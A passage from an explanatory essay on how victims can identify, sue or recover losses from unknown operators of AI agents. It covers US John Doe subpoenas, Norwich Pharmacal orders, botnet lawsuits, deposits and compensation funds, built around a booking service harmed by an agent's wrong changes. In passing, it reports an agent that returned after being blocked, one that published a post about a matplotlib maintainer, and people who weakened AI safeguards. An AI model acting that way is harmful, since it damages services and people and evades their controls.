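| Request to preserve records | Nothing, if it only sends a letter | Vendor, hosting company, platform or payment company | An hour or two of work | The recipient may ignore it |
| US suit against an unknown defendant, with subpoenas | A real defendant, a workable claim and a likely route to the name | Any company a US court can reach | Weeks to months, plus lawyers' fees | Protection of anonymous speech, foreign companies, deleted logs |
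| English Norwich Pharmacal order | An arguable wrong, and a record holder that was mixed up in it | Usually a company in England | The applicant normally pays both sides' costs at first | The court may find the order disproportionate |
| Police investigation | A suspected crime | Anyone the police can compel | Free to the victim, with no deadline | A malfunction may not be a crime, and small losses have low priority |

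If the operator ran the model on its own hardware, there will be no vendor log to find, but the hosting company, internet provider or payment company may still have the operator's name. If the agent used a vendor's model, the service could use a canary search to find out which vendor to ask.

#### Preserving records

A letter from the booking service usually can't force another company to keep its logs. In the United States, however, a communications or cloud provider must keep the records it has for 90 days if the police or another government body asks, and for another 90 if the request is renewed. A service that intends to sue may therefore want to report the incident to the police first, even if it expects little from their investigation.

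Suppose the service takes 20 days to find a lawyer and file a suit, the court takes another 20 to approve a subpoena, and the hosting company's customer then has 14 days to object. The hosting company would answer on day 54 at the earliest. If it names a reseller, a second subpoena could take until day 88. A company that deletes connection records after 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones by either date, unless someone had asked it to preserve them.

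#### A US suit against "John Doe"

US courts let a claimant sue an unknown person under a placeholder such as "John Doe". But the parties normally can't demand evidence until they have met to plan the case, and they can't meet until the claimant knows who the defendant is. Internet Cases' *K-Pop companies seek U.S. court's help to unmask anonymous YouTubers* explains this problem with a suit against an unknown hacker. A court can solve it by allowing early discovery, which lets the claimant subpoena companies that may know the defendant's name before that meeting.

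The claimant has to show good cause. In a case brought by Jimmy Ramirez, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana set out a four-part test that other courts also use. The claimant must:

1. describe the defendant specifically enough to show that this is a real person who can be sued in federal court
2. recount the steps already taken to find the defendant
3. show that the case could survive a motion to dismiss
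4. show that the subpoena is likely to produce identifying information

An agent can't be sued, so the booking service should direct its complaint at whoever operated the agent and cite evidence that an operator exists, such as a payment for the server. The second and fourth parts are easy to meet if the service has kept its logs and its unanswered reports. The third is difficult because a hacking claim is weak when the agent used a valid account, and the €1,800 loss is below the federal hacking law's usual $5,000 minimum. A contract claim is stronger, but federal courts generally hear contract disputes only when more than $75,000 is at stake. The service would probably have to sue in a state court, where the rules on early discovery vary.

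Judges also limit what the claimant receives. In a case described in Internet Cases' *Tesla awarded sanctions where opposing party cited AI-generated cases in discovery briefing*, the court let a claimant obtain only the names, addresses, telephone numbers and e-mail addresses of unknown defendants. The cryptocurrency exchanges that held this information had to send a copy of the subpoena to the affected users, who had 14 days to object. *Batch Labs, LLC v. John Doe*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, includes the defendant's expectation of privacy among the factors to weigh, though the judge granted early discovery.

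Under US privacy law, a civil subpoena can generally be used to get a customer's name from a communications provider, but not the contents of the customer's messages. The booking service might therefore learn who held the account without seeing the instructions that led to the wrong changes.

A name can also lead only to another party that holds identifying records. In an invoice-fraud case published by Midpage, the claimant had linked a bank account to the scheme, then asked to subpoena the internet provider Comcast to identify the person behind an IP address.

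US law lets copyright owners obtain a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. The Jehovah's Witnesses used this process against Cloudflare to identify someone who had uploaded an archive of their religious texts. The uploader and Cloudflare both objected, but the court upheld the subpoena, according to *Court Greenlights Jehovah’s Witnesses’ Unmasking of Online Critic* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. The booking service could use this process only if the agent had copied something the service holds the copyright to, such as its hotel photographs.

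#### Anonymous speakers

US courts require more evidence when a subpoena would reveal the author of an anonymous statement. Skadden's *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018) describes New Jersey's *Dendrite* test of 2001, which requires a claimant to notify the speaker, identify the statements, and provide evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the speaker's right to free speech against the claimant's right to redress. In 2005, Delaware's supreme court kept only the notice and evidence requirements, because it thought the evidence requirement already covered identifying the statements and weighing the two rights. US courts have widely adopted the *Dendrite* factors, according to Stanford Law School's *NY Appellate Court Protects Anonymous Speech Following Juelsgaard Clinic Brief* (2024).

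Moving a guest's arrival from Thursday to Friday expresses no opinion, so these tests shouldn't be an obstacle for the booking service. They would matter much more to the matplotlib maintainer, because the agent published a post about him and its operator could claim protection as a speaker.

#### A European service and an American vendor

A European service may need records from a US model vendor for a case at home. Section 1782 of the US judicial code lets someone involved in a foreign case ask a US court for evidence from a company in the court's district. Some judges also apply a free-speech test to these requests. According to Freshfields' *Ninth Circuit Considers First Amendment Implications of 1782 Discovery*, the requester must first show enough evidence to win at least one claim, and the judge then weighs the harm to each side, so the test can defeat a request that section 1782 would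 otherwise allow.

Civil liberties groups think the protection is too weak. The ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued in a court brief that foreign litigants frequently misuse section 1782 to expose their online critics, and that American litigants use it to avoid free-speech rules at home. This is a serious objection to easy unmasking, because a company could claim that an unwelcome reviewer is a faulty agent to learn who they are. Requiring log entries that show altered records would exclude most such requests but still allow the booking service's.

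A US subpoena normally doesn't bind a foreign vendor with no US presence. A European hosting company may refuse to name a customer without a local court order, because data protection law requires a legal ground for disclosing the name.

#### A Norwich Pharmacal order

English courts can order a company that became mixed up in somebody else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, even if the company itself did nothing wrong. This is called a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1973 case in which a patent owner wanted the customs authority to reveal who was importing a drug that infringed its patent.

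The applicant has to show that somebody arguably committed a wrong, that it needs the information to seek redress, and that the respondent facilitated the wrong and probably has that information. The judge then decides whether disclosure is proportionate. The facilitation requirement would cover a hosting company whose server sent the 1,200 changes, but not a security researcher who only noticed them.

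The booking service could apply without first suing the unknown operator. It would normally have to pay the hosting company's costs as well as its own, and could try to recover them from the operator later. Applying makes little sense for a loss of €1,800, but services can share the expense. If the same agent had harmed 20 services and the application cost €20,000, each would pay €1,000 for a chance to recover €1,800. Since 2022, applicants who plan to sue in England have also been able to ask for permission to serve such an application abroad. However, a foreign company with no English office or assets may ignore the order.

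#### A police investigation

Commenting on a 2011 ruling, the law professor Eugene Volokh noted that the courts' tests for anonymous speakers generally don't apply to government investigations (*Anonymous Speech, Subpoenas and Internet User Identities, and Government Investigations*, republished by Dissent, 2011).

The police may withhold the operator's name while they investigate, which doesn't help a victim who wants to sue before a time limit expires. They may also decide that no crime took place. There was probably no crime if the agent confused two date formats while using a valid account, but the police have more reason to investigate if it returned three times after the service had blocked it.

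### Lawsuits against unknown botnet operators

Courts have dealt with harmful automated systems whose operators nobody could name. In February 2010, Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a botnet of tens of thousands of computers. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that somebody controls remotely, usually to send spam or attack other systems. Without notifying the defendants, a federal court in Virginia issued a temporary order that let Microsoft take the botnet's domains offline. ICANN's *DNS Abuse* explains that notice is withheld because operators who receive it can move the botnet and destroy evidence.

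The operators never came to court. According to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010), they knew about the case, because they tried to knock the website of Microsoft's law firm offline and threatened a researcher. In October the court entered a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond, and transferred 276 domains to Microsoft. Microsoft's account mentions no payment from the operators. Microsoft reported no new infections after the first order, but more than 58,000 internet addresses still showed infected computers at the end of August, so cutting off the operators hadn't cleaned the computers that were already infected.

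A court can ask other companies to help stop operators who have not been identified. In June 2025, in *Google LLC v. Does 1–25*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued a preliminary order against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. The order let Google ask hosting companies to block the botnet's traffic, suspend its services, preserve evidence and hand over records that could identify the operators, all without warning the operators. It gave domain registries three business days to start transferring control of the botnet's domains to Google. The court also allowed Google to notify the defendants by e-mail and on a website because it had no reliable postal addresses for them.

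#### How much of this would work for the booking service?

The most useful precedent is that a court can address an order to the companies whose services an unknown operator uses. The booking service could ask for a similar order addressed to the agent's hosting company and model vendor. An order about domains would achieve little, because an agent can run on a rented server without its own domain.

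The legal grounds carry over less well. The botnet operators deliberately broke into computers with no plausible legitimate purpose, while the booking agent may be doing a customer's errand badly. A court also normally refuses an injunction if money would repair the harm, and €1,800 of staff time is easy to calculate. In the BadBox order, however, the judge found the harm irreparable partly because the defendants probably wouldn't pay damages. The booking service could make the same argument about an operator it can't find.

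Cost is the bigger problem. Google provided a $75,000 bond to cover the defendants' losses if the order turned out to be wrong. That is more than 30 times what the booking service lost, and any lawyers' fees would be extra. Keeping the order secret could also be a mistake in this case, because a careless operator who hears about it may switch off the agent.

A default judgment may not be final. Google sued the operators of another botnet, Glupteba, and obtained a default in February 2022, but the judge cancelled it after two defendants appeared and argued that nobody had served them properly, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*. The court later ruled against them, finding that they had tried to defraud the court, and ordered them to pay Google's legal fees, according to King & Spalding's *Southern District of New York Issues Terminating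 Sanctions*.

#### A case involving AI accounts

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people who had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, weakened the safeguards and sold access to others. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft at first said it didn't know their names or where they lived. By 27 February 2025 it had named four of them, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

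The lawsuit produced some of the leads. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after a court order let the company seize a website the group relied on, members began to blame one another, and some sent accusations to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

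Microsoft found four names in about two months, which is fast, but it ran one of the abused services and has a department for such cases. The booking service would start without the vendor's logs or a team of investigators. It is also probably dealing with a single operator who stays silent, rather than a group whose members quarrel with each other.

### When a name leads to nothing

Identifying the operator helps little if it can't pay or no court can make it pay. Arbel and colleagues note that the people behind an agent may be dead, outside the court's jurisdiction or "judgment-proof", meaning they own too little to be worth suing. If the operator is bankrupt and its creditors receive 5% of what they are owed, the booking service recovers €90 of its €1,800. If the operator lives in a country that doesn't enforce foreign judgments, the service may win in its own courts and still recover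 nothing.

The service can still use the name to refuse new accounts from the same person, warn others privately, and ask the vendor and hosting company to close that person's other accounts.

Sometimes there may be no operator left to find, for example if someone sets up an agent on a server paid for two years in advance and then dies or forgets about it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats cases where nobody can identify a human owner as the most difficult challenge for accountability. Stopping such an agent is easier than assigning responsibility for it, since the hosting company can still switch off the machine. If the agent holds money, a court might let victims claim the money, but someone would first have to establish who legally owns it.

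### Recourse compared

| | Identified agent | Pseudonymous agent | Unidentified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The operator can stop it everywhere | The service can block its account or key, and may recognise it if it returns | The service blocks each new account or address, and the agent can come back |
| Explanation | The operator can compare the changes with its customers' requests | The operator may answer through the vendor or anonymously | The service has its own logs and has to guess the cause |
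| Repair | The operator can list every change and help reverse them | The service does the work, perhaps with some help | The service does the work alone |
| Compensation | A claim, if the law allows it and the operator can pay | A deposit, or a claim after a court order reveals the name | The service's own insurance, or a deposit if it took one |
| Deterrence | Bills, lawsuits, regulators and damage to its reputation | Loss of the identifier and the trust attached to it | Little more than the trouble of opening a new account |

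A pseudonymous operator has more to lose when its identifier is harder to replace. An account with three years of good history and permission to make many changes is valuable. But if anyone can open an equally good account in a minute, blocking the old one deters no one, and a pseudonymous agent is hardly better for the service than an unidentified one.

### Who should pay when nobody can be found?

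Under current law, the booking service usually bears the loss. Proposals to change this would make the companies that supplied the agent pay, or would cover the loss from a deposit the operator paid in advance or from a fund that many operators share.

#### Model vendors

Legislators could make the model vendor pay if it can't or won't identify the customer whose agent caused the harm. Many countries similarly fine car owners for a parking offence unless they say who was driving. Supporters can argue that the vendor earned money from the agent and was best placed to check the customer's identity.

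A vendor that has to pay only when it fails to name its customer can avoid paying by keeping good records. This largely answers the objection vendors would raise, that they don't choose an agent's task, tools or permissions. Privacy is a stronger objection, since every customer might have to show identification so that victims can find a few of them. Arbel and colleagues propose a system of registered credentials that reduces this problem, because the service would see only a valid credential, much as a shop sees a valid credit card.

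Their system could also harm the booking service, because they suggest joint liability for businesses that deal with an agent without verifying its credential. If this covered every business an agent visits, the booking service could be liable to its guests for accepting the changes, even though it was also a victim. Their lighter alternative would require verification only in high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

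Making vendors responsible for small losses may not lead them to keep better records. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 accounts, and each year ten untraceable ones cause €1,800 of damage each. The vendor would owe €18,000 a year. If checking identities costs €2 per account, or €200,000 in total, the vendor will prefer to pay the victims, and the operators will stay anonymous. If each incident cost €50,000, the vendor would owe €500,000, and the checks would be worth their cost if they reduced that amount by at least 40%.

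When operators run an open model on their own computers, there is no vendor to hold responsible. A careless hobbyist would probably not go to that trouble just to escape the rule, but a malicious operator might.

#### Deposits

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents post cryptocurrency as collateral, with larger amounts for agents that have a poor reputation. It recommends starting with liability for the human sponsor and moving gradually to insurance and collateral. One reason is that sponsors who bear all the liability would tightly restrict what their agents can do, though a harmed service might well consider that an advantage.

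The service can hold a deposit without using a blockchain or knowing the payer's name. A wrong change costs the booking service €1.50 to repair. If an account can make 300 changes before staff block it, a €500 deposit per account would cover the possible loss of €450. The unidentified agent would have needed four deposits, totalling €2,000, from which the service could have recovered its €1,800 loss. The agent's operator might also have stopped after losing the first €500.

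Deposits burden honest operators. The travel company would have to tie up €20,000 for its 40 agents. The booking service could avoid this by letting customers provide a verified name and a working contact instead of a deposit. Customers with privacy concerns could still pay the deposit and stay anonymous.

The service would also be the judge of its own claim to the deposit. A neutral arbitrator could hear disputes, and the service could promise to return any deposit it hadn't claimed within 30 days. Stolen cards are harder to guard against because the card's owner can reverse the payment, so services should take deposits by a method that the payer can't easily undo. A deposit won't help when an agent breaks into a service or attacks a person on somebody else's website, because the victim had no chance to ask for one.

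#### A compensation fund

A fund could compensate those victims too. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists public backstops and mutual pools among existing proposals for agent risk. The closest working model is in motor insurance, where EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. A hit-and-run victim can therefore be compensated even if the police never find the car. For agents, a levy of €1 a year on each of two million vendor accounts would pay about 1,100 claims a year the size of the booking service's.

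One objection is that careful operators would pay for careless ones, who would have even less reason to identify themselves. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for agent liability, warns of this moral hazard if insurance isn't tied to checks on how an agent behaves, and suggests lower premiums for systems with safeguards. The levy could likewise be higher for accounts whose holders the vendor hasn't verified. Services could also become careless if they knew the fund would pay for damage that a simple limit on changes would have prevented. The fund could make services bear the first €500 of damage and refuse claims from those that had no such limit.

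Fraud is harder to deal with. A company could blame an unknown agent for its own employees' mistakes, or run the agent itself and claim the money. Motor insurance carries the same risk, so EU law generally lets countries exclude property damage caused by an unidentified vehicle from compensation. A fund for agents that copied this rule would compensate a patient injured after an agent cancelled her operation, but not the booking service.

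It would be sensible for the fund to start with serious injuries, because they are harder to fake than wrong reservations and victims are less able to absorb them. The fund could also take over the victims' claims and look for the operator. A single service that lost €1,800 to an agent has no reason to spend €20,000 tracing it, but a fund that had received 50 similar complaints might have one.
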